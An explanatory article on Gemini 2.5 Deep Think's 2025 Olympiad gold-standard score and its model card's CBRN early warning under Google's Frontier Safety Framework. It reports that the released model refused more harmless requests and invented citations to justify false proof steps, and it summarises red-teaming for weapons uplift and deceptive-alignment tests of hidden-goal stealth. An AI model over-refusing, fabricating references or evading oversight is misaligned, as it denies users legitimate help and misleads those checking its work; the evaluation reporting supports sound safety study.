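# Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and the model card's early warning

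## Background: the contest, the two versions of the model and Google's safety framework

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is an AI model that Google released to paying subscribers on 1 August 2025. It belongs to the Gemini family of large language models, developed by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Eleven days before the release, Google DeepMind had announced that a slower and stronger version of the model had scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students.

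Google released the model with a model card, a document describing a model's uses, limits, test results and safety findings. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not yet rule out that the model had also reached the more serious level that the threshold is meant to warn of.

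The medal and the warning both stem from Deep Think being markedly better than earlier Gemini models at long, difficult reasoning. A model that reasons better about proofs may also reason better about laboratory work, which is a reason to test it for weapons risk. The medal is not itself evidence of that risk, since Olympiad problems don't involve pathogens or toxins. Google had planned for such tests two months before the Olympiad. In *Gemini 2.5*, the May 2025 blog post that introduced Deep Think, Google wrote that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations because the model was at the frontier of what AI could do.

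### The Olympiad

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each country may send up to six contestants. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to work on three problems. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each of the six problems is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and are supposed to be new, so that nobody has seen them in an earlier competition.

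Contestants write out full proofs, and a correct answer with no reasoning behind it is worth little. The coordinator vEnhance explained in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers settle a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, listing the typical kinds of partial progress and what each is worth. After the exam, the leaders of a contestant's own team and the coordinators, who are markers from the host's side, read the script independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score, which is a whole number from zero to seven. If they cannot agree, the jury, made up of the leaders of all the teams, decides.

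The jury also decides after the contest who gets a medal. Under the rules, no more than half of the contestants receive one unless two thirds of the jury approve a larger number, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The score needed for a medal therefore depends on how hard the problems were and how well that year's students did. According to the IMO's *Results*, the gold cut-off was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest since 2005.

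The 2025 contest took place on the Sunshine Coast in Australia, with papers on 15 and 16 July and 630 contestants from 110 countries. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) confirms that silver required 28 points and bronze 19. Seventy-two students won gold, about 11% of the field, compared with a usual share nearer 8%. Five complete solutions and nothing on the remaining problem give a score of 35, and all three British gold medallists reached it by solving the first five problems and scoring zero on the sixth. Bronze scores ran from 19 to 27 points, equivalent to anything from fewer than three full solutions to nearly four.

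Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result for Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. "Gold-medal standard" means that the model's score reached the gold-medal cut-off for students, though the model was not a contestant and received no medal.

### Deep Think and its two versions

Deep Think is a reasoning mode of Gemini. An ordinary reasoning model works through one long chain of steps before it answers, while Deep Think generates several candidate solutions at once, criticises and combines them, and uses more computation. Google also used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train the model to make good use of these longer and wider searches.

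The name Deep Think covers more than one system, and much of the confusion about the 2025 result comes from mixing them up. The gold version is the advanced model that took the IMO problems in July. It takes hours to work through a hard problem, and Google shared it only with a small group of mathematicians and academics. The released version became available to subscribers on 1 August. Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), describes it as a "variation" of the gold version that is faster and easier to use day to day. In Google's internal evaluations, the released version reached bronze level on the same 2025 problems.

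Google's Logan Kilpatrick confused the two versions when he announced the launch on social media. He first wrote that the model that had won IMO gold was now available to subscribers. In a follow-up, he corrected this, writing that the release was a faster variation and that the full gold model was going to mathematicians. Willison (2025) reproduces both posts. The shared product name added to the confusion, since Google's launch post also called the gold version "the official version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

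The model card describes the released version and gives no separate weapons-risk results for the gold version, which was the stronger of the two at mathematics. Google's evaluators tested a preliminary implementation of Deep Think, which had a slightly different prompt for the reasoning stage and different server settings for long outputs than the version subscribers received. Google wrote that it did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment. That seems plausible for changes of this size, though the card includes no comparison that outsiders could use to check this.

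The main events ran as follows:

- **20 May 2025.** Google announced Deep Think at I/O, its yearly developer conference; Android Central's *Google says Gemini 2.5 models are only getting better with Deep Think* gives the day. Google said that a limited circle of "trusted testers" would get the model before the public did.
- **June 2025.** Google gave an experimental version to trusted testers and advanced users, as the Gemini Team recorded in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family.
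- **21 July 2025.** Google DeepMind announced the gold version's IMO score, five days after the students' second paper.
- **1 August 2025.** Google released the faster version and published its model card. Access required the AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*, and came with a fixed number of prompts a day.

Google described the version of Deep Think released in August as a significant improvement on the one it had shown at I/O ten weeks earlier, so the test scores announced in May do not apply to the released version. That version remained at the top of Google's range until 4 December 2025, when *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced its successor's release to subscribers.

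### The Frontier Safety Framework

The warning in the model card came from a procedure that Google DeepMind had set up more than a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the Frontier Safety Framework in May of that year as its own rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Version 2, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, was in force when Deep Think came out. The framework is a company policy, not a law. Google called it exploratory, kept the right to change it, and said its own adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

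Version 2 of the framework covers misuse in three areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research to a destabilising degree. It also has an exploratory part on deceptive alignment, the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. In each area Google defined one or more critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google's researchers set each level by tracing the main ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and working out the minimum abilities it would need. Google described the levels as conservative and conceded that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

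Google runs early warning evaluations on its most powerful models so that it has time to prepare before one reaches such a level. It runs them at regular intervals and whenever a model looks like an exceptional jump over its predecessors. Each set of evaluations has an alert threshold, a result that signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. *Gemini 2.5* describes these thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, so that if today's model stays under the threshold, no model is likely to reach the critical level before Google tests again.

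The safety margin only works if abilities grow fairly smoothly. A large enough jump between two rounds of testing could take a model past the whole margin, which is presumably why the framework provides for extra tests on exceptional models. Google classed Deep Think as exceptional and ran the full set of evaluations on it.

When a model crosses an alert threshold in Google's safety framework, it may be near a critical capability level or may already have reached it, and further evaluation is needed to find out which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model on which Google built the first Deep Think, had already crossed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels, Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google's evaluators investigated further and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level because it still failed too many of the hardest and most realistic challenges. Google responded by testing cyber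 abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

Under version 2 of the framework, Google responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level and analysing the risk, with outside experts where needed. It then draws up a response plan, which must be reviewed and approved by one or more internal governance bodies, such as the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council. More testing may be enough if the model is far from the critical level, but Google may put release or even further development on hold if it lacks adequate safeguards.

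Most plans fall between the two and rely on two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because a thief who has them can remove the model's protections. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse.

For a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), general release happens only if a governance body reviews and approves the case. After release, Google keeps testing the safeguards and updates the case.

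The framework formally requires a safety case before release for models that have reached a critical level, and an approved response plan for models that have only set off an alert. Google nevertheless prepared a safety case for the released version of Deep Think, and had the Responsibility and Safety Council review it before launch, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. The release condition concerns "general availability", which Google defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users, so giving a few mathematicians access to the gold-medal version would not seem to count.

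The critical level at issue for Deep Think was CBRN Uplift Level 1, where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from the model. Under the version 2 definition, a model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and this help makes the actor substantially more able to cause an event with mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve both legitimate research and weapons work. A low-resourced actor has little money or equipment, so the definition covers models that help people obtain weapons they otherwise could not, and it excludes help to state weapons programmes. Google's example of a route to mass casualties is a self-replicating agent, such as a virus.

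In a footnote, Google measures uplift against what a person could do with resources such as textbooks and search engines but no generative AI. A model could therefore reach the level even if a competitor's chatbot already offered the same help. If Google had instead measured uplift against the best model already on the market, each new release would have looked like a small step, however much help the models gave in total.

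Google's definition for CBRN weapons has no numerical threshold. It uses only the words "significantly" and "substantial", and experts have to judge how much those amount to. By contrast, Google tied Cyber Uplift Level 1 to a tenfold or greater cut in the cost or resources needed for a serious attack, and it illustrated the first uplift level for AI research with a doubling of the pace of progress.

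## How Deep Think reached the gold standard, and what the released version could do

### What Google disclosed about the method

Google has published only an outline of how the gold version worked. According to Luong and Lockhart, the team trained Gemini's Deep Think mode further on mathematics, gave it access to a collection of good solutions, and added some advice about Olympiad problems to its instructions.

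Deep Think works on several candidate solutions at once, which Google calls parallel thinking. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) used a later internal version on open research problems. Their paper, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describes parallel thinking as exploring several branches of a proof simultaneously and compares it to tree search, in which a program follows many lines of play or argument.

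A single chain of reasoning tends to reach the model's length limit on problems this hard. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, worked with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning per query. Proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens. On IMO problems the model almost always reached the limit, and the first drafts that Huang and Yang looked at were poor.

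The extra training used reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, which is easy when a program can check a short answer and much harder for a page-long proof that may contain an error in a single line. Luong and Lockhart called their techniques novel but did not explain how they rewarded proofs. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites a Google representative as saying that some of the data came from AlphaProof, Google's 2024 theorem-proving system.

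It is unclear what "access" to the collection of solutions meant. Google's model card lists the collection under training data, which suggests that the model learned from it beforehand. But "access" could also mean that the model could consult the solutions while it worked, which students can't do in the exam hall. The advice in the instructions probably matters less. Luong and Lockhart called it "general hints and tips" but gave no examples.

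Google DeepMind had used a very different method in 2024, when AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems for 28 points, one short of gold. Experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then translated the proofs back. The systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. In 2025 the gold version worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. Willison noted that it had no internet access and used no tools.

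Under the old approach, any proof that passed Lean's checker was correct. The new approach produced proofs in English, which people had to check, and readers can miss a gap in fluent prose. Google therefore needed good human marking, both in July and during development.

Luong and Lockhart did not disclose how much computation the gold version used, how many solutions it explored in parallel, or how the team or the system chose which proof to submit. Readers can infer little about these from the 4.5-hour time limit, because a developer can run more machines in the same time.

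NVIDIA's system at the 2026 IMO shows how much computation can go into six submitted proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, reported that the system began each problem with 384 attempts. Two trained versions of the model then each graded every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were full marks. If none passed, the system wrote 192 revised attempts per round, for up to eight rounds in all. Each finalist was then graded 48 more times. The competition run took about 4,800 hours of graphics-processor time and scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cut-off. Google's system may have worked quite differently, but without similar figures, nobody outside the company can say how much computation it used to score 35 points.

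### What the IMO certified

IMO coordinators graded the gold version's proofs by the same criteria they used for the students' solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 and said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The IMO certified that the answers to problems 1 to 5 were complete and correct. Google also published the proofs, so anyone with mathematical training can check them.

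The certificate covers only the marking. In a closing note, Luong and Lockhart wrote that the IMO's review did not extend to validating "our system, processes, or underlying model". Google's account is therefore the source for the claims that the model kept to the time limit, used no tools and worked directly from the official problem statements. That account is specific and nobody has produced evidence against it, but it is weaker evidence than the marking.

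The gold-medal version scored zero on problem 6, as did most of the 630 students. Only six students solved it completely, and 55 others earned partial credit. Five students had perfect scores on the whole exam, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

OpenAI had announced the same score two days before Google, for an experimental model that solved the same five problems. OpenAI took no part in the IMO's official marking and had three former IMO medallists grade the proofs instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that Google had waited because the IMO's board originally asked all labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had been recognised. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody requested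 a later date. He added that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a formal, Lean-based event about two months earlier, which it declined, and had never offered it a natural-language one. Both accounts can be true if the labs working with the IMO received a request that OpenAI did not. The dispute does not affect whether Google's proofs are right.

### How far the format affects the score

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, argued that an AI system's score means little unless the test conditions are known. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who changes the rules for six students. The leader might give them days for each question, or rewrite the questions in an easier form. The students might have textbooks and computers, share partial progress on the same problem, or be steered away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of the six solutions, or quietly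 withdraw the team if none was good enough. A team that could not reliably reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes, even though the students still wrote every word. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the contest, and said he was not singling out any company.

If Google's account is right, some of these changes did not apply to the gold version, because nobody rewrote the questions and the model had no tools. Others applied to some degree, since parallel thinking resembles a team sharing its progress and the hints resemble a leader's advice. Google did not say whether the system picked the best of many finished proofs.

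The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. Mowshowitz wrote that almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly all of Tao's allowances at once. AI systems can also run many lines of thought in parallel in practice, so there is no reason to forbid it in a test of what they can do. This seems right for the broad question of whether a machine can write such proofs at all, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to compare the model with a gold medallist or predict what a cheaper version will do.

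Huang and Yang's results support Tao's point. They took public models and changed only the procedure around them. The model writes a solution, then gets a second reasoning budget to improve it. Next, the same model, with different instructions, checks the solution strictly and lists every critical error or gap in the justification. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes the check five times. With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six 2025 problems.

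The independent testing project MathArena had earlier given the same models 32 attempts per problem and let each model choose its best attempt for human marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang checked their IMO proofs themselves, but MathArena later ran their procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The model scored 94.5% with the procedure, ranking third among 434 human entrants, and 57.7% without it, ranking 92nd.

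When Google's researchers tried the procedure on a harder set of proof problems, however, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 17.6% to 24.8%. The gold version scored 65.7% on the same set.

### Measuring the released version

The version released to subscribers had the same published training description as the gold-medal version but much less time to think. In the model card, Google reported that the released version scored 60.7% on the 2025 IMO problems, or about 25.5 of 42 points, which is within the bronze range of 19 to 27. IMO scores are whole numbers, so the figure must be an average over several runs.

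The card also lists scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro (31.6%), Grok 4 (21.4%) and OpenAI's o3 (16.7%), but the conditions differed. Google scored Deep Think on one answer per problem, while the other figures come from MathArena, which scored the best of 32 attempts. This may handicap Deep Think less than it appears to, because the model considers many candidates internally before answering, and one of its answers may take as much computation as many from an ordinary model. Google's own evaluators also produced the Deep Think figure, so the marking may not have been equally strict.

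The released version scored 99.2% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying contest with whole-number answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 88.0%, and scores this high leave little room to distinguish between strong models.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison of the two versions. It introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests with 400 short-answer problems and 60 that require a full proof. Half of the proof problems are basic, ranging up to medium IMO difficulty. The advanced half imitates five complete IMO papers, with 18 new problems, reworked versions of the six from the 2024 IMO, and six from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked every proof out of seven.

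| Test | Gold version | Released version | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80.0% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Basic proofs | 89.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Advanced proofs, all 30 | 65.7% | 37.6% | 17.6% |
| New problems only | 61.1% | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| Reworked IMO 2024 | 76.2% | 40.5% | 7.1% |
| USA Olympiad 2025 | 69.0% | 52.4% | 33.3% |

The released version nearly matches the gold version on basic proofs but falls far behind on advanced ones. Its 37.6% on the advanced proofs is still well above the best result from another company, 23.3% for Grok 4 Heavy. On a six-problem Olympiad paper, 37.6% would be about 16 points, too few for a bronze medal in 2025. The gold version's 65.7% would be under 28 points, so it also scored lower on these problems than at the real Olympiad.

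These figures need some caution because the team that made the gold version also made the test and used it to guide development, running 170 internal systems on the advanced proofs. A system developed through that many comparisons will probably score somewhat higher on the test than on fresh problems. Luong and colleagues argue that the gold version did not overfit, since it scored almost as well on the new problems as on the USA Olympiad. But those problems, though new to the public, were part of the same set that guided development. The bias should affect the gap between Google's two versions less than their lead over rivals.

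Epoch AI carried out the most complete outside study of the released version. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Google offered no API for the model at the time, so four evaluators entered 350 FrontierMath problems by hand in the Gemini app. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own benchmark, and its problems range from advanced undergraduate to research level. Deep Think scored 29% on the first three tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest. Both scores were records at the time.

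FrontierMath requires only a final answer, so a model can solve a problem without proving its result. On a variant of one public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes worked out small cases and guessed the general formula from them. Epoch AI attributed the model's progress to wider knowledge and more accurate calculation, and saw little sign of greater creativity. The statistical support for this is weak. The problem writers had rated how much background, precision and creativity each problem needed, but these ratings predicted the model's failures only weakly, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.24.

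The evaluators then posed two problems from the 2024 IMO ten times each, and Deep Think never solved either. In one, a snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that contains hidden monsters, and returns to the start whenever it meets one. The problem asks for the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing, which is three. Deep Think gave the correct answer four times, always with a false argument, and answered 2,022 four times. The other problem concerns functions that satisfy an either-or equation, and asks how many different values a certain expression can take at most. The answer is two. In nine of its ten tries, Deep Think answered one, often inventing citations to justify false steps. In the tenth, it found an example with two values but could not prove that there are never more.

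Both problems were public before the model's training data ended, so a correct solution might have come from memory, but the failures are still informative. AlphaProof had solved the second problem in 2024, which makes Deep Think's failure on it more striking. The gold version seems to have done better. It scored 76.2% on the reworked 2024 paper, which is 32 points. The other four problems are worth only 28 points together, so it must have earned at least four points on altered forms of these two.

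Two mathematicians also tried the released version on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and in six of them it cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. Ivanisvili concluded that every reference needed checking by hand, and found GPT-5 Pro considerably better in this respect. Deep Think was still quick to find the real obstacle in an argument. Dan Romik found its references accurate and was impressed when it caught a logical error in Romik's graduate textbook, but thought it lacked the originality of a good human mathematician.

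Epoch AI gave little weight to the bronze score because it considers the 2025 exam a poor measure. Five of the problems were easy or medium by IMO standards, and the sixth was extremely hard. Every AI system that reached gold solved the first group of five and scored zero on the sixth, so the exam could not distinguish between them. At least 16% of the students solved each of those five problems, compared with 1% for the 2024 function problem. The low scores on IMO-Bench's advanced papers are consistent with this assessment. An exam with more problems between medium and extremely hard might well have given both versions of Deep Think a lower medal or none.

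AI systems have since surpassed this level in mathematics. The Chinese company RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored all 42 points at the 2026 IMO, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced full marks for its own model at the same contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Moshkov and colleagues released the models, data and code behind NVIDIA's gold-level system for anyone to use.

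## How the tests led to the early warning on weapons

Google ran its full set of safety tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. It didn't specify those differences, but the ordinary benchmarks in the model card give a sense of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%.

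In June, after a similar set of weapons tests, Google's evaluators concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, and that models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach it either. By 1 August, little more than a month later, Google could no longer rule out that Deep Think, a model from the same family, had reached that level. This suggests that extra training and thinking time can remove much of a safety margin even within one generation of models.

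### Multiple-choice questions

Google published multiple-choice results from three outside benchmarks. The first, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The second is LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions by the laboratory FutureHouse. Google used its sections on laboratory protocols, biological sequences and cloning. The third, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. Google's evaluators ran each benchmark 100 times with the answer choices shuffled and reported the average, to reduce the effects of chance and answer order.

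Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all of these tests. In June, Google called 2.5 Pro's gains statistically significant, but made no such claim for Deep Think, so some of Deep Think's gains may be small.

Google reasoned that a model that fails these questions probably can't help much with an attack, because an attacker would need the kind of knowledge the questions cover. That knowledge isn't enough for an attack, so a high score doesn't show that the model could help. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests of eight AI companies and also concluded that low scores are reassuring but high scores are very hard to interpret.

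Gemini models already scored too high on these tests for the results to be reassuring. Google had compared 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and published no human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human scores and found that 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Deep Think scored even higher, and Google again compared it only with its own models.

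The benchmarks also differ in how much they resemble laboratory work. Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's test was the most informative because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, the model has to find errors that the question writers inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Many WMDP questions are closer to a science quiz than to laboratory work.

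Google used an early version of SecureBio's test, in a format where only one answer is right. The experts' 22.1% comes from a harder format in which they had to pick every correct answer, so comparing the two scores overstates how well the model did relative to the experts. The easier format can also hide progress. Reed and colleagues point out that two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer, but 35% and 44% when they had to find every correct one.

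### Open-ended questions

Experts in biological, radiological and nuclear risks also judged whether the model's written answers to open-ended questions were accurate, complete and usable in practice. A layperson might ask some of these questions, while others would challenge someone with a PhD and years of experience. The questions covered different kinds of attacker, equipment and intended harm.

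Google gave Deep Think the same prompts as earlier models. Its answers were often more detailed than theirs and sometimes more accurate. In particular areas, some were more precise, and realistic enough that a person might be able to act on them. But the model did not consistently or completely get the user through all the bottlenecks, the complex steps an attack needs to succeed.

In June Google had summed up 2.5 Pro's answers in nearly the same way. The answers had since improved, but the experts found that neither model helped enough with some of the hardest steps. The answers to the open-ended questions alone don't explain why Deep Think triggered the early warning and 2.5 Pro did not.

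Each question covered one short step of a longer process, so the test could not show whether a person could put the steps together. Google published no sample questions or scores. It also ran no open-ended questions on chemical weapons, leaving that subject to the outside testers, so its published internal evidence on chemical weapons includes little beyond a multiple-choice test.

### Red-teaming by experts

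Google also tested Deep Think more thoroughly by having eight internal and seven external experts deliberately try to get harmful help from it, a practice called red-teaming. They worked through specific scenarios and assessed every stage that an attacker with few resources would have to complete. Google chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests and the model's current performance.

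Google then asked the experts how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. They estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published no figures for either question and withheld the scenario details to prevent misuse.

Google said it found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of the red-teaming and the model's general capabilities. Google had described no such internal exercise for 2.5 Pro, so part of the change between June and August may come from better testing. Google also wrote that its evolving methods had made it better at spotting areas of significant uplift. Without the same exercise on both models, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better testing and how much from a more capable model.

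The result of the exercise is hard to turn into a level of risk. Google picked scenarios where there were already signs of concern, which is a sensible way to look for danger but doesn't show how much the model would help in a typical case. The experts also disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without AI, and the added risk depends on that starting chance. Doubling a one-in-ten chance adds far more risk than doubling a one-in-a-million chance.

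Experts can also be wrong about how much a model helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, including the Gemini 2.5 series. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off.

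Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference was not significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The trial was still running when Google released Deep Think, but Hong and colleagues do not list Deep Think among the models participants received. The trial is a reason to treat the red-teamers' estimates with caution, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

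Results were very different for on-screen tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The novices with AI models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The two results are compatible if the models are good at supplying knowledge but much worse at teaching hands-on skills. Google's own tests were all on-screen, and experts judged how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

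In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming can reveal a dangerous ability but can't establish how much a model helps non-experts in general, which requires a study with a comparison group and a criterion fixed in advance. In their own study for Amazon, people with limited training wrote attack plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were model-assisted. The model-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions of expert quality, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit in only one of the four CBRN domains. Google's exercise was closer to the screening that comes before such a study, and alert thresholds are meant for that screening.

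### Outside testers

Independent groups that Google did not name tested the model with their own methods. In earlier rounds, they had generally found that Gemini models could summarise information and suggest broad strategies but did not produce the complete, error-free protocols that an attacker with few resources would need.

Google had only interim results from the testers when it released Deep Think. They found that the model was good at breaking down complex questions and better at planning than its predecessors, and that its answers were specific and sometimes usable. However, the answers varied from one attempt to the next and occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice.

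Such mistakes matter more for the low-resourced attacker in Google's definition than for a trained scientist. An expert red-teamer can spot a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice may spend weeks on it. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models that do well on benchmarks helped their participants so little. The red-teamers' estimates may therefore be too high if they did not fully account for their own expertise.

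Google wrote that this testing would continue. It had not added the final results to the card by November 2026, when Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, still gave 1 August 2025 as the date of the card's latest version.

### What Google concluded

Google judged that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to have reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. For the critical capability level (CCL) itself, the card's summary entry is "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached".

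Google said that the model had reached the alert threshold, but left open whether it had reached the critical level. Press coverage confused the two. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported only that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, and explained the threshold as meaning that the model could significantly help low-resourced actors develop weapons of mass destruction, which describes the critical level.

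Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that if the evidence cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, Google labels it as possibly having reached that level and adds safeguards, even without proof of danger. The rule includes a margin for the limits of the tests, so weak tests make an "undecided" result more likely. For Deep Think, the evidence consisted of expert opinion, unfinished outside work and benchmarks that could no longer provide reassurance.

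Outsiders can't check how close the decision was, because Google published no score or formula for the CBRN alert threshold and did not identify the scenarios and stages that led to the finding. Google stressed that a real attack is difficult and prone to failure, since it takes restricted tools and materials as well as specialised skills. None of the published tests measured whether a user of Deep Think could overcome those obstacles.

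### Which model the tests covered

Google's evaluators tested the preliminary implementation of Deep Think without the new safeguards, so the results reflect the model's capabilities rather than what a subscriber could get from it.

The card has no weapons results for the gold version, so the published finding doesn't put an upper limit on what that model could do. In its framework, Google says its evaluators try to equip a model with extra software and other aids, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. The gold version's much longer thinking time seems to be such an aid. It's unclear how much this would help with weapons questions. Longer thinking can't supply missing facts or laboratory skills, but it might well help the model plan better and catch some of the errors that the outside testers found.

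### The other safety tests

Deep Think did not reach a critical level in any other area. In cybersecurity it met the alert threshold, as 2.5 Pro had. But it solved only three of the 13 hardest challenges in Google's test of autonomous hacking, up from one for 2.5 Pro, and four of 12 hard challenges in a separate test of attack skills. For AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a human engineer several hours, and left out two that need internet access. Deep Think averaged 0.96, where 1 represents a carefully prepared human solution, which was below the alert threshold. Google tested for deceptive alignment with challenges in which a model has to understand its own situation or pursue a hidden goal without being caught. Deep Think passed three of 11 on situational awareness and one of four on stealth, not counting a fifth stealth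 challenge that earlier models had solved and Google assumed Deep Think would too.

Google also ran ordinary content-safety tests, which cover harms such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous advice. Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro overall, and its rate of policy violations in text was 16.3 percentage points lower. It did slightly worse with images, though Google did not consider those failures egregious. It also refused more harmless requests, which contributed to a 9.9-point drop on a test of following instructions while staying safe.

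## What the warning set off: safeguards, criticism and the later verdict

### The safeguards

Google released Deep Think without knowing whether the model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, and relied on extra safeguards to make the release acceptable either way. If the safeguards work, a subscriber can't get dangerous help from the model even if the model is capable of giving it. Google described the safeguards in about two pages of the model card.

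Google's experts and outside partners began by writing threat models, which set out step by step how an attacker with few resources might try to cause mass casualties. They looked for the bottlenecks in each attack. An attacker who can't get past one bottleneck fails, however easy the other steps are, so help with bottlenecks is the most important to block.

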